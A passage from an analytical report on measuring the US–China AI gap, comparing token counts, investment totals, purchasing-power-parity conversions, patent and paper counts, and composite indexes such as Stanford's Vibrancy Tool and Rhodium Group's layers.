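### Weighting tokens by quality

An obvious improvement is to give more weight to tokens from better models, and the simplest weight is price. Suppose country A processes 50 trillion tokens a day at $5 per million and country B processes 140 trillion at $0.50 per million. A's tokens are worth $250 million a day and B's are worth $70 million, so A leads by 3.6 to 1 in value even though B processes 2.8 times as many tokens. B would match A's total value only if its tokens were worth about $1.79 per million.

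A token count weighted by price equals the companies' revenue if they collect those prices in full, and it omits free use unless the analyst assigns free tokens a price.

Prices also reflect profit margins and subsidies, not just quality. Suppose A's companies keep 80% of their revenue after the cost of serving customers, while B's keep a little over 40%, in line with the estimates for closed and open models. Serving A's tokens then costs $50 million a day and serving B's costs about $40 million, so most of A's lead came from its higher profit margins. If B's companies are instead selling at half of cost, to win customers or with help from the state, their tokens cost $140 million a day to serve, and B is far ahead by cost. But weighting tokens by cost isn't a good solution, because it gives a country a higher score for having inefficient chips.

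Another option is to weight tokens by the tasks they complete:

tasks completed = (tokens ÷ tokens per attempt) × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose A's models use 200,000 tokens per attempt at an ordinary software job and succeed 80% of the time, while B's models use 400,000 and succeed 60% of the time. If both countries used all their tokens on such jobs, A would finish 200 million a day and B would finish 210 million. On harder jobs with the same token use, A's models might succeed 40% of the time and B's only 5%.

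| Weight | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 trillion tokens | 140 trillion tokens |
| Price | $250 million | $70 million |
| Cost, if B's companies make a profit | $50 million | $40 million |
| Cost, if B's companies sell at half of cost | $50 million | $140 million |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 200 million | 210 million |
| Hard tasks completed | 100 million | 17.5 million |

Completed tasks are the best of these weights because they're what customers want, but nobody counts them for a whole country. Tasks also differ in value, so an analyst has to weight a repaired payment system differently from a wedding toast. Analysts usually use prices for this, which brings back the problem of margins, though at least the price would be for a finished job.

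### The case for counting tokens

Token counts are more useful for measuring diffusion than frontier capability. They include free use, which revenue excludes. They also reflect how heavily people use AI, whereas a user count gives equal weight to someone who asks for one recipe a month and a programmer who runs agents all day. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the official number of generative AI users in China rose by about 16%, while the token count rose fivefold.

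The token count has the opposite weakness, since a few companies can produce most of it. If ByteDance does account for 86% of China's tokens, the total mostly reflects how that company's products are doing, and it could double without any new factory adopting AI. Using the two counts together reduces both problems.

Chinese officials see the token as an economic unit. Liu calls it "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand," Gordon reports, and told Zhu that tokens can be measured, priced and traded. He also calls token use a key indicator of how much value the AI industry creates. The statistics bureau cited daily token use in its briefing on the economy in the first half of 2026, alongside production figures for chips and 5G smartphones. Token services already count toward the output of China's data industry, which was about $1 trillion in 2025, according to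 Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026).

Economists have long used electricity consumption as a rough check on economic activity, and token counts could do something similar for AI. But a token, unlike a kilowatt-hour, is not a standard unit, so the count is safest for tracking one provider over a short period, if that provider keeps counting in the same way.

Liu also said the rise to 140 trillion showed that China's AI sector had become much more competitive. Many people in China doubt that more tokens mean stronger AI. Tencent, for instance, said that its Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times more token calls in its first week than Hunyuan 2, but this does not make the model 68 times as good. The economists Ouyang and Huang (2026) argue in *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* that the value a token creates differs sharply between uses.

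Zheng compares American models' tokens to sports cars and Chinese models' tokens to buses. He would judge a token by how quickly the answer arrives, how many tokens a system produces per second, how many users it serves at once, and how safe and stable it is. These are good measures of a service, but none measures whether the answer is right. Zheng also blames the gap on hardware rather than software. Hardware can't be the whole explanation, since CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on chips it rented and still found the model well behind the best American ones.

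Yang worries about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. Companies have begun to judge employees by their token use, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested giving engineers token budgets worth half their salaries. Zheng thinks paying people by the tokens they use would be plainly unreasonable.

He prefers to count the AI agents that complete tasks for people each day, a measure that Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, proposed in 2026. The research firm IDC estimates that the world had 28.6 million active agents in 2025 and will have 79.4 million in 2026. This measure comes closer to counting finished work, but agents vary widely in size, and someone still has to check that they completed their tasks. Yang describes shopping sites where AI bots haggle with each other, using large numbers of tokens to no real purpose.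 A count of daily active agents would need a rule for whether to include such bots.

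## Comparing spending at purchasing power parity

Money looks like a better common unit than tokens because yuan can be converted into dollars. According to Stanford HAI, American AI companies raised $285.9 billion from private investors in 2025 and Chinese ones raised $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to one. If money measured capability directly, we would expect Chinese models to be much further behind than five or seven months. They aren't, partly because the two totals cover only one kind of spending, and partly because a dollar's worth of yuan doesn't buy the same amount of engineering, concrete or computing in China as a dollar buys in the United States.

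### What the 23 to one leaves out

Stanford HAI takes its totals from the data firm Quid, which counts private financing, such as venture capital rounds, for AI companies that have received over $1.5 million since 2013. The Chinese total is a good measure of money going to startups. PitchBook (2026), another data firm, counted $10.5 billion of Chinese AI venture deals in 2025.

A few very large deals dominate the American total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single 2025 round, more than three times what all Chinese AI startups raised that year. Much of that money is spent on chips. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's 2025 compute bill at $16.3 billion, also more than all Chinese AI startups raised.

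Neither country's total includes money raised on the stock market. This matters more for China in 2026, because the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax are public companies. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies the Chinese economy, found that these two, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports that they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from private investors and stock offerings in the first eight months of 2026. The 2025 ratio was therefore out of date within months, though American fundraising also jumped. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* puts Chinese startups' total for the first quarter of 2026 at $16.2 billion, against about $172 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone. PitchBook had counted only $9.1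 billion in China by April 12, so estimates of startup funding alone can differ by nearly a factor of two.

The totals also omit government money. Chinese governments invest through guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return and steer capital toward official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. If nearly all of that came after 2013, it averaged about $17 billion a year. Adding $17 billion to China's 2025 total would cut the ratio from 23 to about 10.

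That is probably too generous to China. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, which appears to describe the research behind the estimate, explains that the researchers identified over 9,000 AI companies from keywords in business registrations. A company can mention AI in its registration without doing much AI work. The number of new funds has also fallen, from an average of 238 a year from 2013 to 2018 to 115 a year since. Some of the funds' deals may already be in Quid's data.

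The biggest omission is what large companies spend from their own cash flow and borrowing. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that Chinese internet companies, state telecoms, Huawei, AI labs and data center operators will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. It puts American data center investment at around $800 billion. According to 华尔街见闻's *AI大战*, Goldman Sachs counts only the big internet and cloud companies and gets over $750 billion for five American companies and $100 billion for four Chinese ones.

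| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Capital spending by the big internet and cloud companies, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | over $750 billion | $100 billion | 7.5 |
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | about $800 billion | $139 billion | 5.8 |

These rows can't be added together. When investors give OpenAI money, OpenAI pays some of it to cloud companies, which use their income to buy chips, so the same dollar could appear in the first row and again in the third.

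Even the third row has gaps. Tencent's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 include 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments that don't count as capital spending, nearly as much as the 59 billion yuan that does. Chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia from an American cloud company would be counted in the American total. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* reports that Beijing is drawing up a plan to put around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) into AI data centers over five years. That comes to about $59 billion a year, but China Mobile and China Telecom are to run the centers, so some of it could be counted as their own spending.

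### Revenue

Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* gives the annualized figures behind this estimate, as of September 2026. Anthropic earned about $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion, while ByteDance earned about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Zhipu $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

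The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover selling access to their models, so they miss most of what AI adds to those companies' advertising and shopping businesses. The American figures also miss this contribution, as they leave out Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta altogether.

Chinese customers also pay less for similar services. Zhipu's chatbot subscription costs about 79 yuan a month, or roughly $12, and ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. If that gap were typical, valuing Chinese sales at American prices would raise them from 10% of the two American labs' revenue to about 18%. The two subscriptions aren't equally good, so 18% is probably too high.

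Open weights make a bigger difference. When Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash in late August, Zhipu handled 88% of the model's tokens on OpenRouter. Twenty days later, total use of the model had risen 17%, but Zhipu's share had fallen to 22% because 26 other companies were selling the same model, eight of them at lower prices. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. If that held for all of DeepSeek's $1 billion in revenue, customers would be spending about $12 billion on its models, more than all six companies earn. That seems too high, but even if DeepSeek's share were several times larger, most of the spending would still go to other companies.

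### Purchasing power parity

Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a currency conversion rate based on what the same basket of goods costs in each country. If a basket costs $100 in the United States and 400 yuan in China, the PPP rate is four yuan to the dollar, regardless of the market exchange rate.

The two rates differ because market exchange rates tend to even out only the prices of things that people can ship. A phone costs about the same everywhere, since traders would otherwise buy it in one country and sell it in another. Traders can't do this with haircuts, so haircuts stay cheap where wages are low. Converting a poorer country's spending at the market rate therefore usually understates how much it buys.

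The World Bank's International Comparison Program is the main source of PPP rates. National statistical offices collect prices for items on a common list, specified tightly enough that a bag of rice in Shanghai matches one in Chicago. The program averages the price ratios within about 155 categories, such as rice or men's clothing, and weights each category by how much each country spends on it. It then adjusts the results so that comparing China with the United States directly gives the same answer as comparing them through India.

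In the program's 2021 round, China's purchasing power parity rate was about four yuan to the dollar, while the market rate was about 6.5. A yuan therefore bought about 60% more in China than it would have bought in the United States after conversion at the market rate.

### Why a general rate fails for AI

Multiplying Stanford HAI's Chinese total by 1.6 gives about $20 billion and cuts the US-to-China ratio from 23 to 14. The same correction raises Rhodium Group's $139 billion to about $224 billion. But 1.6 is an average over everything an economy buys, including food, rent and hospital care. It would be right for AI spending only if Chinese companies got the same discount on chips as on local services such as haircuts.

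Some inputs seem to be cheaper in China. Goldman Sachs says that data centers cost much less to build there. Engineers' pay is probably lower too, although the gap is likely smaller for the best researchers, whom American companies also want to hire.

Electricity is only about 7% of the hourly cost of owning a recent Nvidia chip, so halving the price of electricity would cut the total by less than 4%.

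Chips are probably more expensive in China. At Epoch AI's rough prices, Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs half as much as Nvidia's B300, but about 3.4 times as much per unit of speed. The two chips cost the same per unit of memory bandwidth, so weighting speed and bandwidth equally makes the Huawei chip about 1.8 times as expensive for its performance. However, Epoch AI assumed the Huawei price, and Chinese companies can also get some Nvidia chips.

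An AI-specific PPP would also need weights based on how much labs spend on each input. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into compute, staff and other costs, but it couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest, so even the American weights are incomplete.

### Two countries with different shopping lists

Suppose country A has expensive engineers and cheap chips, and country B has the reverse. Each spends its budget on a different mix:

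| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 at $30,000 | 4 at $50,000 |
| Engineers | 1 at $300,000 | 4 at $75,000 |
| Cost at its own prices | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost at A's prices | $600,000 | $1,320,000 |
| Cost at B's prices | $575,000 | $500,000 |

Converted at exchange rates, B spends 0.83 times as much as A. B has four engineers, each of whom would cost $300,000 in A, so at A's prices B's inputs are worth 2.2 times A's. At B's prices, engineers are cheap and A's ten chips are expensive, so B's inputs are worth 0.87 times A's.

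Both sets of prices are valid, but each country looks larger when its inputs are valued at the other's prices, because buyers use more of whatever is cheap at home and those inputs are expensive at the other country's prices. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who described it in a 1951 study of Soviet output.

The usual compromise is the geometric mean, the square root of the two answers multiplied together:

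√(2.2 × 0.87) ≈ 1.4

An ordinary average would give 1.5, but the result depends on which country is the base. Swapping the countries gives A 0.8 of B's inputs, which implies that B has 1.25 times A's. The geometric mean gives the same answer either way. The International Comparison Program uses it for each pair of countries before the final adjustment.

By this compromise, B spends 17% less than A but gets about 40% more inputs, because inputs that cost a dollar in A cost about 60 cents in B.

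### Engineers can't always replace chips

B has 40% more inputs, but whether it can build a better model depends on how well extra engineers make up for missing chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which they reduce their use of an input, relative to the other, when its relative price rises by 1%. At σ = 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. At very high σ, one can replace the other at a nearly constant rate.

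If A has chosen its mix sensibly and both countries work the same way, a standard formula for B's output relative to A's is

(½ × 0.4^ρ + ½ × 4^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

B has 0.4 times as many chips as A and 4 times as many engineers, and A spends half its budget on chips and half on engineers.

| How well engineers replace chips | σ | B's output relative to A's |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0.40 |
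| Poorly | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Fairly well | 1 | 1.26 |
| Perfectly, one engineer for every ten chips | infinite | 2.2 |

B is ahead only if σ is above about 0.73. Below that, it has a team of underemployed engineers waiting for chips.

The compromise figure of 1.4 also depends on an implicit value of σ. Chips cost 6.7 times as much relative to engineers in B as in A, and B uses a tenth as many chips per engineer. If B bought exactly what it wanted at those prices, σ must be about 1.2, and the formula gives 1.4.

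But export controls both raise the price of chips and limit how many a country can buy at any price, so B may have only four chips because nobody would sell it a fifth. We then can't infer from its purchases how well engineers replace chips. If σ were 0.5, another chip would be worth about $750,000 to B, fifteen times the $50,000 it paid for each of the others. Any index that uses the $50,000 price would then overstate B badly.

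Evidence from Chinese labs is mixed on whether engineering work can replace chips. DeepSeek cut the arithmetic per token 18-fold, but Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026, and its researchers could not fix the problem that week. Engineering probably replaces chips better over a year of research than when a lab must serve customers at short notice. The substitution is also limited because American labs can copy the published techniques and run them on more chips.

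### What defense economists did

Defense economists had the same problem, because armies also buy a mix of cheap local labor and expensive equipment. A statistician can't observe the price of a unit of national defense, so Robertson (2019), in *International Comparisons of Real Military Purchasing Power*, built a rate for 59 countries from the prices of inputs. The method splits a defense budget into personnel, operations and equipment, and combines their prices as

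e = wᵃ × pᵇ × rᶜ

Here w, p and r are the prices of the three inputs, measured in yuan per dollar for China. Each exponent is the average of the two countries' budget shares for that input, and the exponents sum to one. This is a Törnqvist index, and for the invented countries A and B it would give 1.42, almost the same as the geometric mean.

To compare Chinese and American military budgets, Robertson based the exchange rate for labor on economy-wide wages, adjusted for schooling. The method uses the general PPP rate for operations and the market exchange rate for equipment, on the grounds that countries can trade weapons and machinery. In 2017 the market rate was 6.8 yuan to the dollar, but the rate for labor of the same skill was only 1.2. This method put China's budget at $481 billion instead of $228 billion, or 79% of the American budget instead of 38%.

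Later versions moved it back down. In a 2021 article on VoxEU, Robertson put China's 2019 budget at 1.62 times its value at market rates, and *The Military Rise of China* (Robertson 2023) put it at 59% of the American budget. These are big revisions for a method that uses only three prices and their weights, and anyone who builds an AI rate should expect similar ones.

Robertson found on VoxEU that the defense PPP rate gives China a military budget only 10% larger than the general PPP rate does. This gives some support for using general PPP to compare armies, which employ many people, but little for using it to compare AI infrastructure, where the money mostly buys equipment.

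Two of the method's assumptions don't hold for AI chips. It assumes that buyers choose freely to minimize their costs, but they can't do that when chips are rationed. It also assumes that trade keeps equipment prices similar across countries, but the American government has spent years trying to stop sales of AI chips to China. A purchasing power parity rate for AI therefore needs actual Chinese chip prices, adjusted for the chips' performance.

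Robertson's caution about interpreting the results does apply to AI spending. Military spending measures inputs rather than power, and one year's budget doesn't show what an army has accumulated over time, which its strength depends on. Likewise, a year of heavy spending on data centers adds to a country's stock of chips but doesn't show how large the stock is or how well anyone uses it.

### What went wrong with computers

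Adjusting equipment for quality can outweigh everything else in a comparison. In *The Impact Of Computer Prices On International Comparisons Of Labour Productivity*, Wyckoff (1995) studied how nine OECD countries measured the output of their computer industries and concluded that their price indexes differed largely because each country adjusted for improvements in computers in its own way.

Suppose computer makers in two countries run identical factories, and both increase their sales by 10% a year without hiring anyone. In one country, statisticians use a quality-adjusted price index, such as a hedonic one, and find that prices fall 15% a year, so measured output per worker grows 29% a year. In the other, statisticians barely adjust for quality and find that prices rise 7% a year, so measured output per worker grows 3%.

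When Wyckoff replaced each country's price index with the American one, the growth rate of labor productivity in the industry changed by more than a factor of ten for several countries. The paper advised against using the official data to compare productivity in this industry. *Computer Price Indices and International Growth and Productivity Comparisons* (Schreyer, 2002) later examined how swapping the price indexes would change measured growth in whole economies, since national methods still differed.

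The same thing could easily happen with AI services. Suppose spending on them doubles in a year in both countries. If American statisticians use a matched-model index and find that prices fell 7%, they will report that the quantity rose to 2.2 times its old level. If Chinese statisticians use a hedonic index and find that prices fell 40%, they will report 3.3 times. China's quantity would appear to grow faster only because the methods differ. Using one country's index for both would be safer, as in Wyckoff's test, though an American index would bring peculiarities of the American market into the Chinese figures.

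### A rough rate for AI infrastructure

Robertson's formula can be adapted to Rhodium Group's $139 billion. Assume that 70% of AI infrastructure spending goes on chips and servers and 30% on buildings and power equipment, in both countries, and that the buildings cost 60% as much in China as in the United States. These are guesses, though not wild ones. The relative price of the whole package is then

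c^0.7 × 0.6^0.3

where c is the Chinese price of chips relative to the American price for the same quality. Dividing $139 billion by the result gives the spending at American prices:

| Method | China's 2026 spending | Share of the US total |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rate | $139 billion | 17% |
| General PPP rate | $224 billion | 28% |
| AI rate, chips cost the same (c = 1) | $162 billion | 20% |
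| AI rate, counting speed and bandwidth equally (c = 1.8) | $106 billion | 13% |
| AI rate, counting speed only (c = 3.4) | $69 billion | 9% |

The general PPP rate moves the estimate in the wrong direction unless Chinese companies get chips at close to American prices. Some do, at least for part of their needs. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese access to Nvidia's H200 was easing in 2026, with shipments from August. A company that buys H200s at around the American price has a c near 1, while one that relies on Huawei has a much higher c. The national figure is therefore probably between 10% and 20% of the American total, which doesn't improve much on the 17% from the exchange rate. The choice of conversion rate matters less here than the earlier choice between counting startup funding and counting infrastructure.

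The gap looks much smaller when measured by data center power capacity. Goldman Sachs reports that China's capacity had reached 60% of the American level by mid-2025 and argues that its computing power can't be as small as its spending suggests. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracked over 1,000 Chinese sites for SemiAnalysis, found over 24 gigawatts, or 43% of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. It also notes that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

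But gigawatts include data centers that do no AI work, and they measure buildings and power supply, which are the cheap inputs in China. This is the Gerschenkron effect again. A country where concrete is cheap and chips are scarce will have a lot of concrete per chip, so it will look strongest when capability is measured by concrete.

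## Counts of patents, papers and models, and composite indexes

Comparing counts of patents and research papers doesn't require an exchange rate. Stanford HAI's 2026 report counts them by country and also counts citations, the references that later patents or papers make to earlier ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
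| Citations of AI patents granted 2010 to 2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |

China got six times as many AI patents as the United States in 2024, but American patents got nearly twice as many citations in figures that go back to 2010. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of patents would give the average American patent almost eleven times as many citations as the average Chinese one, which is far too high because the periods differ. The United States still had 42.8% of new AI patents in 2015, and older patents have had more time to collect citations.

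American patents receive some citations for reasons unrelated to quality. US law requires applicants to disclose any earlier work they know of that bears on their claims, so American patents tend to list more references. Stanford HAI notes that inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, so most of those extra references go to other American patents.

A simpler check is whether anyone ever cites a patent. After ten years, 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. If the patents granted in 2024 are cited at the same rates, about 55,000 Chinese patents and 13,000 American ones will have a citation within ten years. China would still lead by more than four to one. American filings also often cite Chinese patents, which would be strange if most of those patents were worthless.

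The gap in quality is smaller for papers. The average American paper gets about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one, and China leads in both total papers and total citations. But Stanford HAI counts only English-language publications, and it couldn't assign a country to 39% of them, a larger share than the United States and China combined.

Among the 100 most-cited papers, the American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. Adding those to China's 41 would put China ahead, unless ten or more of them also had mainland authors and were already counted.

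Counts of highly cited papers are also becoming a worse measure of frontier AI capability. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most cited papers in 2022 and only six in 2024, but they made over 90% of the notable models in 2025. Methods that a lab keeps secret don't add to its country's count of papers.

### Notable models and researchers

Stanford HAI takes its list of notable models from Epoch AI, whose staff pick models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance, heavy use or many citations. The list keeps growing as they add older models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* used a version of the list from a month before Stanford's and found 45 American models and 31 Chinese ones for the same year. The American lead for that year grew from 14 models to 20 in a month because of changes to the list rather than new releases.

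The count also gives every model on the list the same weight. In 2025, OpenAI had 19 notable models, Alibaba had 11, Anthropic had seven and DeepSeek had four, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the top American model on Arena in March 2026. Companies that release many versions of a model may have more chances to get on the list.

Counts of researchers can't currently be used to compare the two countries. Stanford HAI's data firm, Zeki, identified 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, but its data do not cover talent in China. The data show that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, though arrivals still slightly exceed departures. The flow between the United States and China probably matters most for the rivalry, and a dataset without China is a poor guide to it.

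### How a composite index works

A composite index combines many such counts into one score per country. Its builders choose the indicators, convert them to a common scale so that patents can be combined with dollars, weight them, and add them up. Several organizations publish such indexes, and Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares how the main ones choose, group and weight their indicators.

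Stanford HAI's own index is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe a version with 42 indicators in eight groups, called pillars. It rescales each indicator with

score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest values are those of any country in the index. The leader gets 100 and the last country gets 0.

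Rescaling already involves a judgment. The United States had 23 times as much private investment as China in 2025, so this formula would give China a score of about 4 on that measure. If the index scored countries by rank instead, and China came second among the 36 countries, its score would be 97.

The formula also makes every score relative. If the United States led on a measure and both countries doubled their output, China's score would hardly move. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, avoids this problem by fixing the top and bottom of each scale in advance.

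The choice of indicators can favor one country too. In the 2024 version, the education pillar counted only university AI programs taught in English. Five of the 42 indicators came from LinkedIn, which closed its Chinese service in 2023. The tool gives countries with no data for an indicator the median score of all countries, so China could get an average score for AI hiring only because its data were missing. The infrastructure pillar had no indicator for AI chips, and it counted supercomputers from a public list that relies on owners to submit their machines, which Chinese owners have largely stopped doing.

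Each indicator and pillar then gets a weight from 0 to 10. Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median as its default. They thought education and responsible AI were important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries better than others. So a low weight can mean that something matters little or that its data are uneven across countries.

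With the default weights, the United States scored 70.06 in 2023 and China 40.17. Users can change the weights with sliders. China published the most AI journal and conference papers that year, so a user who set every weight except the one for those papers to zero would rank China first, with a score of 100.

The current edition came out in November 2025 with data through 2024. Business Today's *Global AI race* (2025) gives the scores as 78.6 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. China's score fell by three points in a year when its models were catching up on most tests, but this isn't evidence that China got weaker, because the index's components also changed. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that the new edition has 23 indicators in seven pillars, which no longer include education and diversity. India's jump from seventh place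 to third may also be partly due to this change.

The best-known rival is the Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media started in 2019 and now publishes under the name of its newspaper, The Observer. The South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race* reported that the first edition forecast China would overtake the United States in five to ten years. Five years later, in the 2024 edition, the United States scored 100, China 54 and Singapore 32, according to Coughlin's *The world's AI superpowers ranked*. Taiwan News reports that the latest edition ranks 93 countries on 108 indicators, grouped into implementation, innovation and investment, and again puts the United States first and China second.

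### Two reasonable sets of weights

Suppose two countries have these scores out of 100:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 100 | 80 |
| Chips | 100 | 20 |
| Research papers | 40 | 100 |
| Adoption | 40 | 90 |
| Total with weights of 40%, 30%, 10% and 20% | 82 | 66 |
| Total with weights of 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% | 64 | 76 |

A is well ahead under the first set of weights, which fits the American bet on the best model, and B is well ahead under the second, which fits the Chinese bet on adoption. The data are the same, so which one ranks first depends only on what the people who chose the weights already believed about AI.

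Published rankings do this too. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion article in a telecom trade publication, ranks China first with a score of 96.0 and the United States tenth, behind Sweden and Finland. The index gives higher scores to countries that use AI in places like factories, ports and power systems. When AI and compute are weighted heavily, the United States rises to third.

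### Papers can't replace chips

Apart from the choice of weights, adding scores is a problem because it assumes that any strength can make up for any weakness. With equal weights, B averages 72.5 and A averages 70. If B lost all its chips, its average would fall only to 67.5, still close to A's, although B couldn't run any models. In economists' terms, averaging assumes an infinite elasticity of substitution between papers and chips.

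One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. A very low score drags down the total, and a zero makes the total zero. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an average to a geometric mean in 2010 partly for this reason. The strictest rule uses only the lowest score, on the theory that the scarcest input sets the limit.

| Way of combining the four scores | Country A | Country B |
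|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 72.5 |
| Geometric mean | 63 | 62 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 20 |

Under a geometric mean, A overtakes B without any change in the scores or their weights. A geometric mean doesn't always change a country's rank, however, and the United States stays tenth on the FNTV index.

Taking the lowest score goes too far for AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all come from its shortage of compute, which fits the theory. But Rhodium Group finds that Chinese companies narrowed the gap in models, partly through better algorithms and distillation, while the gap in infrastructure widened. That couldn't have happened if compute were a strict limit.

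The weakest-input rule also treats a shortage of papers like a shortage of chips. Country A scores lowest on papers and adoption, but its labs can read B's papers for free, so having few of its own barely limits them. Running a model on another country's chips requires payment and permission. A sensible index would apply the rule only to inputs that a country can't easily get from abroad, and its builders would have to decide which inputs those are.

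### Rhodium Group's layers

Rhodium Group divides the technology into eight layers, from raw materials to finished applications, and scores each from 0 to 4, mainly by converting market shares. It does not combine these into an overall score. It compares China with what it calls the G7+, meaning the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union and six partners, including Taiwan and South Korea.

| Layer | Rhodium Group's verdict |
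|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant |
| Energy | China leads |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | Parity |
| Connectivity (such as 5G equipment and cables) | G7+ slight edge |
| Connected devices (such as phones, drones and robots) | China dominant |
| Digital applications and services | G7+ dominant |

Scoring each layer separately improves on a single score, because it shows where each side is weak and doesn't let China's strength in magnets offset its weakness in chips. But Rhodium averages the scores of the parts within each layer, which creates the same problem there. An AI chip needs both a processor and high-bandwidth memory. If China scored 2 on processors and 0 on this memory, its average would be 1, even though it couldn't finish any chips once its stockpile of foreign memory ran out. Rhodium itself says that,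 on optimistic assumptions, China could make enough processors for over six million Huawei AI chips in 2027, but the supply of memory would limit how many it could finish.

The verdict of parity on models is also odd. Rhodium reports that Chinese models still trail American ones in performance but had 41% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, against 31% for American models. Its model layer covers both performance and adoption, so parity probably means that China is behind on the first and ahead on the second. Averaging frontier capability with diffusion hides this difference, which is the most useful finding in the data.

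The layers also depend on each other. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centers, more than double the projected American capacity. But Huawei's main system in the comparison needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same computing, so China's supply would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts with Nvidia's hardware. Combining the two layers shows that China's weakness in chips reduces its lead in energy.

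Rhodium's scores need care when used to compare the United States alone with China, because the G7+ includes the Taiwanese, South Korean, Dutch and Japanese companies that American chip designers rely on. South Korean companies have about 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron has the rest. The comparison also depends on which layers are included. Rhodium included raw materials and devices because it thinks the usual list of chips, cloud and models makes the United States look stronger than it is. Its reasons are good, but counting how many layers each side wins again relies on a choice of weights.

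### Where counts and composites are useful

Counts work best for following one country over time, provided the method stays the same. China's rise from under 20% of AI patents to 74.2% in about a decade is too large to be an artifact, even if many of the patents are trivial. The fall in the American share of top-cited papers is similarly informative. Composite scores can be compared across years only within a single edition. The Vibrancy Tool calculates past years with its current indicators, so a user can compare 2019 with 2024 in the same edition, but shouldn't compare scores from the 2024 edition with those from the 2025 edition.

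Composites are also useful for countries that train no frontier models. Benchmark lags can't distinguish Portugal from Chile, and neither has a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, but their governments may still want to know whether they are short of talent, data or investment. WITSA (2026), an international federation of technology industry associations, scores 105 economies on seven pillars. Entrepreneurship has the lowest average score, at 30.6, while data averages 62.8. Even if the overall ranking isn't useful, a government can use findings like this to decide which pillar to look at first.

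Dividing patent counts by population makes small countries easier to compare with large ones, but it can produce odd rankings. South Korea had 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, about twice China's 7.0 and three times the American 4.7, which fits its large electronics industry. Luxembourg came second with 12.3, but that is only about 80 patents, so one company moving its patent department there could change the ranking.

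## Which measures mislead forecasts

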